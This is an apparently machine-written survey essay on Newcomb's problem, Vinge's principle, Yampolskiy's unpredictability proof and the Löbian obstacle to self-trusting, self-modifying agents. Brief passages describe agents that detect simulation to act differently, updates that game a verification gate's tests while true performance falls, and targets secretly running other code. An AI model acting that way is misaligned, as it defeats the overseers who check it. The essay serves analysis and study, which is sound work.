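# Whether predictors can reliably outthink the agents they predict

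## What a predictor has to do, and why its ability is in question

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the field that studies how agents ought to choose. In it, an agent chooses between two options after a predictor has forecast the choice and acted on the forecast. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. Philosophers still disagree about the answer.

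The usual version has two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor, which may be a person, a machine or something else, forecast what the agent would do. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all this and knows that such forecasts are usually right, but does not know which forecast the predictor made.

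| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Target takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Target takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Within either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing, but people who one-box usually end up with far more than people who two-box. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that if the predictor is right nine times in ten about both groups, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. One-boxers continue to average more until the predictor's accuracy falls nearly to 50%.

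### What the decision theories recommend

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that an agent would most like to learn it had performed. It favours one-boxing, because leaving the $1,000 behind would be strong evidence that the other box contains a million.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects. It favours two-boxing because the target's choice cannot change what the opaque box holds, and taking the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

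Under functional decision theory (FDT) and the related updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses as if it were deciding what its decision procedure outputs wherever anyone runs or models that procedure. Both theories favour one-boxing because a good predictor models the agent's procedure, so choosing one box also settles the forecast.

These theories depend on the predictor to different degrees. EDT needs only a reliable correlation between forecast and choice, whatever its source. FDT needs a closer connection between the agent and the predictor's model of it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares the two to calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which may differ in design but will still agree on a sum. It argues that a poor model weakens this connection without removing it. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), the post that launched UDT,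 goes further and has the agent inspect the predictor's program to judge its accuracy. By contrast, CDT's defenders hold that the case for two-boxing stands even if the prediction is certain to be right, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. They can still grant that someone who expects to meet the predictor would do well to cultivate a tendency to one-box beforehand, though the value of doing so depends on how accurate the predictor is.

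Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) notes that the problems on which EDT and CDT disagree typically involve a highly accurate predictor of the agent's acts. Some involve no predictor, such as medical cases in which a hidden condition causes both a habit and a disease, so doubts about predictors don't affect them. Those doubts matter for Newcomb's problem and several of its relatives, including some in which the predictor is an ordinary person. In Parfit's hitchhiker, which Soares discusses with a fare of $10,000 in *Notes on "Can you control the past?"*, a driver rescues a traveller from the desert only if he foresees that the traveller will pay once they reach the city, when the traveller no longer gains anything by paying. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes an extortionist who predicts whether a company would pay a ransom before deciding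 whether to encrypt its data.

### What there is to predict

Nozick asked his readers to imagine a being "in whose power to predict your choices you have enormous confidence". He gave the being a long record of success but did not say how it made its predictions. Neal is stricter, making his predictor part of the physical world and unable to see the future. It may examine the target without harming it, and it may know the target's age, school grades or place of birth. The target sits down to decide only after the predictor has filled the boxes. The target has pencil and paper, can take as long as it likes, and can abandon any view it held before.

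The task looks hard because the predictor has to foresee where a piece of thinking will end before it has begun. Some philosophers have doubted that anyone could ever be in such a situation. Neal quotes Arif Ahmed, who says it "never has faced and never will face any real person". Neal disagrees, at least if the predictor needs only modest accuracy.

How hard the task is depends on what exactly the predictor is trying to foresee, and there are at least four candidates.

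The hardest thing to predict is an agent's exact action, such as the next move in a chess game, the wording of a letter or the lines of a drawing. There are very many possibilities, and a prediction that is nearly right may be no more useful than one that is far off.

A forecaster might instead know the probabilities of an agent's actions. A tennis player may have noticed that her opponent serves wide seven times in ten. This is useful to her, but even if the figure is exactly right, she will be wrong about three serves in ten if she always guesses wide.

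A predictor can also try to identify the agent's disposition, the settled tendency that fixes how it chooses in one kind of situation. Unlike the action, a disposition may already exist when the predictor makes its forecast. The remark about cultivating a tendency to one-box relies on this, since the tendency leads first to the forecast and later to the act. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) models the target's disposition and the prediction as separate variables. The disposition can be any decision function, and the prediction is a single number, the probability that the predictor anticipates two-boxing. To illustrate how little such a predictor may need to understand about a person, Soares imagines a being named Omicron who cannot work out what you would draw if someone handed you a pen, but can easily work out whether you would one-box.

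Last, a predictor can forecast the outcome an agent will bring about. Someone who can't predict a strong chess program's next move can still be nearly sure that it would beat them.

Newcomb's predictor only has to predict whether the target will take one box or two, not how it reasons, how long it hesitates or which hand it uses. Knowing the target's disposition would be enough if the target then acts on it, but it might not, given Neal's freedom to reconsider. Probabilities help to the extent that they favor one choice over the other. Forecasting that the agent will end up with as much money as it can get is less useful, because it doesn't settle which boxes the agent will take. Which choice would earn the most is the disputed question.

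### What "more capable" can mean

The doubt here is narrower than Ahmed's. It concerns how the predictor's abilities compare with the target's, and a predictor can be more capable than its target in several different ways.

In this dispute, intelligence means skill at finding good options and sound conclusions. Computing power is the number of steps a mind or machine can carry out in a given period. A dull program on a fast computer has plenty of computing power but little intelligence. Time can partly replace computing power, because a slow machine that runs for a year may get as far as a fast one does in an afternoon. The predictor and the target may have different amounts of time. Neal lets the target think without hurry in the deliberation room, but nothing in the story rules out a predictor that has studied the target for a decade.

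Data can improve a predictor's accuracy independently of its intelligence, so a clerk with records of ten thousand earlier choices may forecast the next one better than a genius with none. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) contains a proof that the player's expectations about the predictor's extra data can determine the better policy. One-boxing is better if the player expects the data to make the predictor nearly omniscient about the decision, and two-boxing is better if the player expects it to leave the predictor about as uncertain as before.

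The remaining advantage is closer or earlier access to the target. A predictor with a brain scan or a copy of the target's source code has closer access than one that sees only behaviour. A parent or programmer has earlier access, having known the target since before it could deliberate about boxes. A predictor can have such access even if it is weaker than its target. In the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), the researcher Abram Demski considers a target that has far more processing power than its predictor, where each has the other's source code.

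*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* shows how much the mixture of advantages can matter. It follows a modified version of FDT through a series of predictors:

- One goes by nationality alone, in an imaginary world where Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. It has data and next to no insight, and the agent should two-box.
- A shrewd human judge has some insight into the agent's reasoning, but only a gut feeling to go on. Usually the agent should still two-box.
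- A predictor that runs a full simulation of the agent's decision process has access and computing power together, and here the agent should one-box.
- Finally the agent becomes sharp enough to tell whether it is inside the simulation. Its best plan is then to one-box if simulated and two-box if real.

The advice changes twice, the second time because the target improves while the predictor stays the same.

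### The objection

The objection to taking Newcomb-like problems seriously for very capable agents can be put as a short argument:

1. An agent faces a Newcomb-like choice only if someone has forecast that choice well enough to tie the forecast to it.
2. Forecasting an agent that well takes a mind at least as capable as the agent's own.
3. A superhuman agent will meet few minds as capable as itself, or none.

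It follows that superhuman agents would seldom face Newcomb-like choices. Which decision theory they should use in such choices would then matter little in practice, even if the question remained philosophically interesting.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which draws on a familiar idea about machine intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* states that anyone who could predict a smarter agent's exact choices would be just as smart. That claim concerns intelligence and exact actions, but step 2 needs it to hold much more broadly, for any advantage the predictor has and for a forecast as coarse as one box or two. Step 1 leaves open what counts as "well enough". Step 3 seems most plausible for a lone superhuman agent among humans, and much less plausible if there are several such agents or copies of one.

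The objection comes in three forms. The most common is that the target is smarter than the predictor. People who raise it appeal to Vinge's principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, which is the claim that a less capable reasoner cannot predict a more capable one's exact actions in a complicated enough domain. The second is that the target can work out what the predictor expects and do the opposite. Vanessa Kosoy, replying to Demski under Finnveden's post, argues that an agent much more powerful than its predictor could do this to ensure that the predictor is wrong. The third, which requires the least of the target, is that it can choose at random, for example by flipping a coin.

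Only the objection about smarter targets depends on intelligence. To do the opposite of what was forecast, an agent needs to know the forecast and have a reason to spoil it, and a very simple agent could meet both conditions if someone showed it the forecast. To randomize, an agent needs a coin whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee. Someone could therefore reject Vinge's principle and still think Newcomb's predictor unlikely to succeed, or accept the principle and think it irrelevant.

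Some critics of the objection reply that the predictor may have other advantages, such as more time, computing power or data, or access to the target's code. Others say that Newcomb's predictor has to foresee only one of the target's decisions. A third reply is that rationality narrows what an agent will do, so a highly rational target might be easier to predict than a less rational one. Statisticians can add that a predictor who knows how groups of people differ in their habits can beat chance without understanding anyone's reasoning. It is harder to say what such a forecast means for a target who knows which group it belongs to.

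One reply to the objection is that a capable target may have good reason to be easy to predict, since in Newcomb's problem the million goes to agents whom the predictor expects to one-box. Demski answers Kosoy in a similar way. He grants that the stronger agent could make itself unpredictable, but replies that in this case it "has no special motivation to do that".

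## The argument that a weaker mind cannot predict a stronger one

The claim that predicting an agent takes a mind at least as capable usually rests on a chess example. IBM's program Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch by 3.5–2.5 in 1997, according to *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026). Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could "play chess at least as well as Deep Blue" by making those moves. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't play that well, so by writing it they gave up the ability to foresee its moves "without machine aid".

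The argument is that someone with the right forecast for every position could use the forecasts as instructions and win. This works only if the forecasts cover every position that comes up and arrive before the player's clock runs out.

Vinge's principle extends this limit on prediction from chess to any domain that is complicated enough. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* adds that the limit holds even if the weaker agent knows the stronger one's goals. The name comes from a rule that authors cannot write fictional characters much smarter than themselves. Arbital recounts that when Vinge proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Authors can partly make up for this by spending a week on a reply that the character gives in a second.

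### Why the domain has to be rich

The principle fails for tic-tac-toe. Most adults who have played a few games know how to avoid losing, so a superintelligent opponent could at best draw against them. They can also say which moves it might make, though not always which one it will choose, since several may be equally good.

Chess is different because nobody can search all of it. The entry *rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to a particular reasoner, to the extent that it has too many irregular possibilities for the reasoner to find all the best strategies and its known rules don't make it easy to prove that some event or goal is out of reach. AISafety.info requires only one of these conditions. This looser definition suits chess, where the rules are fully known but the best moves often aren't.

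The entry ranks domains from tic-tac-toe as a purely logical game, through chess and go, up to the human brain, the internet and the real world. It places real-world tic-tac-toe above logical go because a real player can do things the rules don't mention. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) imagines a machine that never loses on the board but could also turn its transistors into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

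Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but the novice still knows that it won't knock the board over. In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent uses facts that people don't know, so they might not recognise its plan as a good one even if they saw it. Yudkowsky's example is someone from the eleventh century looking at a sketch of an air conditioner.

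He also grants that an agent can be hard to predict without being smarter. A program that is worse than people overall may search possibilities that people rarely think about, and he believes most stories of AI systems doing surprising things fit this description. A surprising action therefore doesn't show that the agent is more capable than the observer. This weakens the link between capability and predictability on which the objection to Newcomb's problem relies, but it also gives the predictor another source of error, since even a less capable agent may be hard to predict.

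### Surer of the winner than of the next move

Vingean uncertainty is Arbital's term for the position of a weak player who can't foresee a strong opponent's next move but fully expects to lose. As the opponent gets stronger, the player becomes less confident about the opponent's exact moves and more confident about the result. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the same argument with the chess engine Stockfish 17 and applies it to AI systems that act in the world.

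To show how both can be true, Arbital describes a hypothetical second program, RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a human player assigns a probability to each legal move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to the player's probabilities. The player therefore assigns the same probabilities to either program's next move, but expects a much easier game against RandomBlue.

A surprising move has different implications depending on which program makes it. Suppose the player gave a move a 2% chance. If Deep Blue makes it, the best explanation is that Deep Blue rated it higher than every alternative, including the move the player liked best, so the player is probably in more trouble than it seemed. If RandomBlue makes it, the move was chosen at random and is probably a bad one that improves the player's chances.

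A reasoner that could trace every move to the end of the game would have no such gap between its beliefs about moves and about results. People can't calculate that far, so they rely instead on knowing that Deep Blue selects moves because those moves help it win.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky says he plays chess too poorly to distinguish Kasparov from a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". He would guess the same next move for both, so his belief that Kasparov is better shows up only in his forecast of who will win. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city, where he can't guess the turns but is sure of the destination.

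The friend only has to know the roads, not be smarter than the passenger. A commenter under the essay makes a similar point about a thermostat set to 20°C. The room's temperature is easy to forecast. It is harder to forecast when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, not because the thermostat is intelligent.

An observer might fail to foresee an action for two reasons. The passenger lacks information about the city, and a map would help. The chess player can see the whole board but cannot work out what follows from it. Only the second kind of failure supports Vinge's principle. A Newcomb predictor could fail in either way, but a weaker predictor that knows the target well may have all the information it needs.

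### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof of something close to Vinge's principle. He concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its ultimate goals. The proof takes a few sentences and works by contradiction:

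1. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
2. Suppose some person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
3. That person can then make the same decisions.
4. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
5. This contradicts the definition, so no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.

Line 2 doesn't specify how many decisions the person predicts, and the proof fails if it is only one. When Deep Blue is in check and has a single legal move, a beginner can predict that move with certainty, but this doesn't make the beginner any better at chess. Line 4 follows only if the person predicts all or nearly all of the decisions. The journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* makes this explicit in its subtitle, which refers to predicting "all actions" of a smarter agent.

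The claim that nobody can predict every action implies only that everyone will get at least one wrong. They could still make few mistakes, and they could be right about any particular decision.

The difference matters most over long sequences. If a forecaster predicts each of a program's moves with 95% accuracy, and the errors are independent, the chance of predicting all 40 of the program's moves in a game is 0.95^40, or about 13%. The forecaster would fail to predict every move in most games, but the same accuracy on a single choice between one box and two would be far more than Newcomb's problem requires. The forecaster might also remain a much weaker player than the program, because the missed moves could be the ones that win games.

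Those misses probably won't be random, which supports the objection. A weak player naturally looks for the best move and assumes that the opponent will make it. This works when both players would choose the same move and fails when the stronger one has seen further ahead. A predictor that relies on its own judgement in this way will tend to go wrong when the target's judgement is better.

But an agent that is stronger overall can still be weaker at particular tasks. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives Stockfish's rating as 3700, over 800 points above the highest any human has reached. The essay also describes a drawn position that people can easily judge better than Stockfish can: White has extra pieces but no way to use them. Yampolskiy's proof doesn't account for cases like this because it treats smartness as a single quantity.

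Line 3 assumes that whoever can predict a decision can also make it, which isn't true if the prediction takes too long. A reader commenting on Arbital's article points out that a person could in principle work out Deep Blue's exact move by following its program with pencil and paper. Doing so would require patience more than talent, but it would take far too long to be useful in a match.

If a program always responds to a position in the same way, its programmers can quickly learn its next move by running a second copy on a computer. Arbital's phrase "without machine aid" excludes this case, so predicting a program by simulation is compatible with Vinge's principle.

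Whether running a copy of an agent counts as predicting it makes no difference to Newcomb's problem. Some people would say it doesn't count. A contributor to Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011), for example, defines predicting an event as knowing a shortcut to its outcome, and a full run of the program is no shortcut. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem only has to have its answer before it fills the boxes, and they will hold the same money whether it got that answer through insight or by brute calculation.

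**Do the same decisions show the same intelligence?** People who cheat at chess by copying an engine make the same decisions as the engine, but nobody concludes that they are as good at chess. A defender of line 4 could reply that the cheat and the engine together are as good as the engine. That seems right, but it removes the contradiction, because line 1 compares the superintelligence with people who don't have a copy of it.

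Playing strength isn't enough for prediction either. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* describes the Maia project, whose engines learn to play the moves that people at a given level would play. An engine that looked only for the best move would fail to predict many of a beginner's mistakes, however strong it was.

Yampolskiy later reviewed his own result with Brcic in *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021). They list it as proved but not rigorously, with the question "definition of superhuman?" beside it. They say the proof depends on a definition it never states, and that its form doesn't rule out occasional, imperfect predictions that are precise enough to use. They then ask how much predictability, short of perfection, would be enough.

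### What "precisely and consistently" leaves open

Yampolskiy makes a similar concession in the original paper, writing that unpredictability "does not imply that better-than-random statistical analysis is impossible". He means that unpredictability limits how well such analysis can do, and he expects the limit to matter most for superintelligent systems in unfamiliar domains.

The proof doesn't establish where that limit lies. A person who predicts a superintelligence's decisions correctly 60% or 90% of the time can't reproduce all its decisions, so line 3 never applies. Yampolskiy suggests a rule of thumb that the predictor's surprise will be proportional to the gap in intelligence between predictor and target. He doesn't derive it, and it can't hold in every domain, because in tic-tac-toe the surprise stays small however large the gap becomes.

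He also mentions Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will show a given kind of behaviour. This limit applies to clever and stupid predictors alike, and it rules out only a method that works for every program. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe, in an essay on AI safety, that engineers still build reliable calculators even though no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will behave like one.

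### Intelligence as the ability to predict

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect smarter systems to be harder to predict because they consider intelligence closely tied to predictive ability. In their view, a system uses better methods of prediction as it becomes more intelligent. They doubt that a system would deserve to be called intelligent if a much less intelligent one could still easily predict what it would do.

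They develop this into an argument about self-prediction. They claim that an agent cannot know for certain how its deliberation will end without going through it, because the result depends on weighing the reasons. If a simple method could predict the agent's decisions with certainty, a sufficiently intelligent agent could use it on itself and learn the result without deliberating. Since they think this is impossible, they conclude that no such method exists.

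They acknowledge that the argument rests on an intuition about deliberation, and it covers only methods that are both certain and simpler than the agent. They accept that people often predict their own decisions with high probability. One of them, for example, can be fairly confident of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking about it in detail. They also accept that an outside observer who knew enough about someone's brain could in principle foresee whether that person would choose pasta or ratatouille, although the calculation would take far more computing than the choice itself. They worry that such an elaborate predictor might itself be a general intelligence, and would then need a predictor of its own. This is a serious difficulty for people trying to guarantee that an AI system is safe, but not for Newcomb's problem, which sets no limit on the predictor's intelligence.

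If intelligence does include predictive ability, a smarter target will also be better at modelling its predictor. The target may know the predictor's evidence and method, and perhaps its conclusion. A mild version of this occurs in chess, where a strong player can often tell what trap a weaker one is planning. A forecast based on how the target usually behaves may fail once the target takes the forecast into account.

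How well a superhuman target could do this depends on the predictor. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that some tasks are so hard that even unlimited intelligence would not make anyone very good at them, and gives predicting the human brain as an example. If so, even the most capable target could not fully predict a human predictor. The same limit would apply to a superintelligence trying to predict a person, so being much smarter than its target would not guarantee that Newcomb's predictor succeeds.

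### From a whole game to one choice

These tests don't refute Vinge's principle as a limit on predicting whole courses of action. In a rich domain, a weaker mind can't reliably predict every step a stronger one will take unless it has a copy of the stronger mind or comparable help. If it could, it would be able to act just as well.

The Deep Blue argument is much weaker when applied to Newcomb's problem. Suppose a person correctly predicts that a superintelligence will one-box. The person can copy that choice, but anyone can already one-box. The prediction hasn't made the person as capable as the superintelligence, so there is no contradiction, and the argument gives no reason to think the prediction was impossible.

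Having only two options isn't enough to make a stronger mind's choice predictable. Five yes-or-no questions can identify one of 20 legal chess moves if each question roughly halves the list. Someone who could predict Deep Blue's answers to all such questions, in every position, could work out its moves and play as well as it did. The principle rules that out for a weaker player, so a weaker mind must be unable to answer some two-way questions about a stronger one. For example, a novice may only be able to guess whether Deep Blue will sacrifice its bishop on the next move.

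Newcomb's predictor has to predict only one choice, which might be easy or hard to predict. The target may have a habit of one-boxing, in which case anyone who knew of the habit could predict the choice. Or the choice may depend on a long chain of reasoning that includes a step no weaker mind would have thought of. Vinge's principle doesn't determine which kind of target the predictor will face.

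## What can be known about an agent whose actions cannot be predicted

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they had good reason to expect it to play well. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* argues that their knowledge of how it searched through possible continuations justified an abstract belief that the program was trying to win and reasoning effectively to that end. Vingean reflection is this kind of reasoning about an agent whose exact actions one cannot predict. The agent may be one's own successor or one's future self. A chess player who decides to think for another minute doesn't know what she will think, but she expects her thoughts to be aimed at winning.

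Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote a technical report on the subject for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement, *New report*, explains that because of Vinge's principle, a self-improving agent has to reason abstractly about its smarter successors.

The usual model of a rational agent, which maximizes expected utility, doesn't allow for an agent that can't predict its own later actions. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, gives the example of backward induction. The agent works out its best choice at the last step, then at the step before, and so on back to the present. It has to decide what it would do in every later situation before it can act, which leaves its later self nothing to work out.

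The report therefore reviews work on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. MIRI thinks real agents are unlikely to act on proofs alone, but considers proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning available.

### What a parent can say about its successor

Suppose a program controls the gate of a dam and must never flood the town below. It is deciding whether to hand over to a successor with better sensors and a faster processor. It can't say that at noon on Tuesday the gauge will read 4.1 metres and the successor will open the gate by 37%. But it can read the successor's code and establish a rule:

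> Whatever the gauge reads, the successor chooses a new setting for the gate only if it has proved that setting safe. Otherwise it leaves the gate at the default.

The word "whatever" is a quantifier here, an expression like "every" or "some" used to make a claim about a whole range of things without picking one out. Arbital gives the general principle that a successor's sensory information, cognitive state and actions should appear only inside quantifiers. The parent's rule fits this principle because it mentions no particular reading, proof or setting.

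Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent made up of a suggester and a verifier. The suggester proposes an action, along with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as that of a default action. The verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action; otherwise it takes the default, which might be to do nothing. The suggester can be very clever without having to be fully trusted, because the agent acts on a suggestion only after its proof has been verified.

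In this model, an agent can rewrite its own code just as it can take any other action. It approves a rewrite only if it has a proof that the new version will do at least as well as the default.

### Where Löb's theorem gets in the way

The parent at the dam would like to argue as follows, where T is the formal system in which the successor writes its proofs:

1. The successor's code shows that it changes the gate's setting only when it has a proof in T that the new setting is safe.
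2. If T proves a setting safe, the setting is safe.
3. So the successor will change the gate only to safe settings.

Reading the code is enough to establish line 1. Line 2 is a problem when the parent also reasons in T, because the parent must then prove in T that T's own proofs are reliable.

A theorem M. H. Löb published in 1955 makes this impossible in any useful way. Suppose T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" for some statement φ. Löb showed that T can then prove φ itself. His argument uses a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then φ is true". Any system with enough arithmetic contains such sentences.

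- Suppose T proves L. T can then also prove that it proves L, and the two together give a proof of φ. T can carry out this reasoning, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
- By assumption, T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Combining these, T proves "if T proves L, then φ is true".
- But that is L. So T has proved L, can prove that it has done so, and can therefore prove φ.

If the parent could prove line 2 for every setting, it could therefore prove every setting safe, including one that would drown the town. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the equivalent is a proof that the default is the worst of all possible policies. An agent with a sensible proof system can't prove such things, so it can't prove line 2 either and has no grounds to approve the successor. This is the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. It also affects the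 Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove the change is worthwhile.

The obstacle arises even when nothing is wrong with the successor. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes a series of agents that take turns to continue, quit or explode. Quitting has a payoff of 0 and exploding has a payoff of −10. Continuing yields a bonus that halves at each turn, plus whatever follows from the next agent's choice. Each agent goes down a list of actions and payoffs and takes the first action it can prove will yield at least the listed payoff. The agents would do best to continue forever, and none of them would explode. But suppose the next agent's list begins with exploding, at a payoff better than −10. The current agent can't prove that their shared proof system is consistent, and an inconsistent system proves everything, including that exploding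 yields that payoff. The current agent therefore can't prove that the next one won't explode, and it quits if the payoff for quitting is on its own list.

A similar problem affects delegation. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own system. When the assistant reports that it has proved a sentence, the machine can't act on the report until it has fetched the proof and checked every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

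Weaver considers letting the machine act on "A is provable" whenever it could act on A. This solves the problem with the assistant, but the machine may be able to prove that each of infinitely many cases is provable without being able to prove that they all hold. He proposes a logic based on assertibility, a weaker notion than truth. A system using this logic can prove that all its theorems are assertible, but it can't infer from this that they are true.

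### Partial remedies

Adding an axiom that the successor's proofs are reliable would make the shared system inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares also give an informal example of the harm such trust can do, which they call the procrastination paradox. An agent's only goal is to press a button at some point, and it doesn't care when. It can press the button now or wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have a sound argument that a still later self will, so it concludes that waiting is fine. Every later self reasons the same way, so the agent never presses the button.

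One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker proof system than its parent's. Fallenstein and Soares start from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and build a tower of systems, each with an extra axiom that the system below it is trustworthy. An agent that starts seven levels above ZFC can approve a successor six levels above it, but after seven rewrites it reaches ZFC and can't justify another rewrite this way.

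They find more promise in an infinite sequence of systems in which each guarantees the reliability of the next, so the agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. The guarantee covers only certain statements, such as a claim that a checkable condition like "the AI has not destroyed the world by time t" holds at every future step.

According to *Vingean Reflection*, two other constructions avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. But neither lets an agent save time by copying the decision of a duplicate that has already solved the same problem. In most designs, the agent also can't use a theorem it proved a week ago and wrote in a notebook, because it can infer that it once had a proof but not that the theorem is true.

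Later work has mostly tried to do without exact proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They count an agent as trusting its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self. They prove that agents using UDT have this kind of trust, provided rewards depend on what agents do and not on how they decide.

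There are two versions of the result. In one, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. The proof takes a few lines, but the agent has already decided everything its later self will do, so it isn't really trusting anyone whose actions it can't predict. In the other, the agent decides one action at a time, which is more realistic, but the proof has to assume that the agent's choices fit together well. Demski and colleagues themselves call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable". They also try narrower assumptions, including one under which each self-modification can change only one choice.

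Löb's theorem therefore no longer seems to rule out self-trust in general, but there isn't yet a convincing account of how an agent could trust a smarter successor. Using probabilities doesn't remove every difficulty either. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces full certification with the weaker goal of approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

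### What a predictor can learn from a standard of proof

A predictor has an easier task than the parent at the dam, because it only needs to know what its target will do, while the parent needs to know that its successor's actions will be safe. Löb's theorem does not prevent the predictor from reading in the target's code that the target acts only on proofs.

The predictor can also use a different proof system from the target's. Mathematicians generally assume that ZFC is consistent, although ZFC can't prove this if it is true. Someone who trusts ZFC can therefore draw conclusions about a ZFC-based agent that the agent can't draw about itself.

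In the button case, such knowledge is enough to predict the agent's exact action. Suppose the agent presses the button by default and will wait only if it finds a proof in ZFC that waiting is at least as good. If it waited now, it would wait at every later step too, because its code and situation would be the same. It would then never press the button, so the statement it proved in ZFC would be false. A predictor who trusts ZFC can therefore conclude that the agent will press the button now, however clever the agent's suggester is.

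Suppose the successor running the dam can prove that 40 different settings are safe in today's conditions. The predictor can rule out the settings that would flood the town, but it can't tell which of the 40 the successor will choose. The choice depends on which proofs the successor finds first and what else it wants from the river, and a more capable successor may notice advantages that the predictor would miss.

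In both cases the predictor works by elimination. If it knows an agent's standard of proof, it can work out what the agent won't do, though many possibilities may remain. Ruling out one option is enough when there are only two, so this method suits Newcomb's problem if something in the target's design excludes one-boxing or two-boxing. Many designs exclude neither. If the predictor knows only that the target wants money and demands proof before it acts, the target might have a proof in favour of either choice, depending on what it assumes about the boxes.

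Elimination also requires the target's proof system to be consistent, since an agent with an inconsistent system could find a proof in favour of any action. A very capable target might use a system so strong that a weaker predictor has no good way to judge its consistency. The predictor could still have evidence of consistency, such as a long history without a known contradiction, but its forecast would no longer be certain.

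### Whether the agent matches its description

A sceptic can reply that all these forecasts depend on the agent working as described. A proof about a design applies to a real machine only if the machine has that design. Fallenstein and Soares allow for this in their model by including some probability that the agent won't next make an observation and carry out the action its policy prescribes. Their proofs also use a mathematical definition of expected utility that contains nearly everything the agent assumes about its environment. If the gate at the dam has rusted half shut, the successor may have a valid proof that a setting is safe, but only for a gate that opens properly.

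Checking an agent's design more carefully helps only up to a point. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies automatic gates that decide whether to accept a proposed update to an AI agent. It proves that no gate that always reaches a verdict can accept all the real improvements and nothing else. For any such gate, the paper constructs an update that computes the gate's verdict, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. A gate that decides partly by chance also can't keep its error rate to one third or less on every case.

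A gate can meet a weaker standard if it runs each program for a limited time and considers a limited number of proposals. It can then reliably find an update that improves the agent's score on those tests, if there is one. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this score rises every time while the agent's true performance falls. This supports the sceptic, because a predictor who learns about the target through short tests could become more confident in a description that is becoming less accurate. The impossibility result supports the sceptic less, since it concerns gates that must judge every possible program, whereas a predictor may have to understand only one, which may have a simple verifier.

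In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin suggests requiring every self-modification to carry a proof, so that people can still prove things about a system that rewrites itself. This would help with changes to the software, but not with a broken sensor or a target secretly running a different program.

The description also has to remain true until the target chooses. Demski and colleagues note that CDT recommends switching to a different decision theory in Newcomb's problem. If the target can edit itself, a predictor that finds CDT in its code on Monday therefore can't be sure that it will two-box on Friday. Finding UDT would be somewhat more informative, because their theorems show that, under their assumptions, a UDT agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it might still do so when indifferent.

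These doubts make the forecast less certain but not worthless. If a predictor is justifiably 95% confident that the description will still be accurate when the target chooses, and the description determines the choice, the predictor can be at least 95% confident in its forecast.

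## Agents that work out the prediction and do the opposite

A predictor with an accurate description of its target can still fail if the target works out the prediction and does the opposite. Logicians call this technique diagonalization, and Moser and colleagues used it to build an update that defeats an automatic gate.

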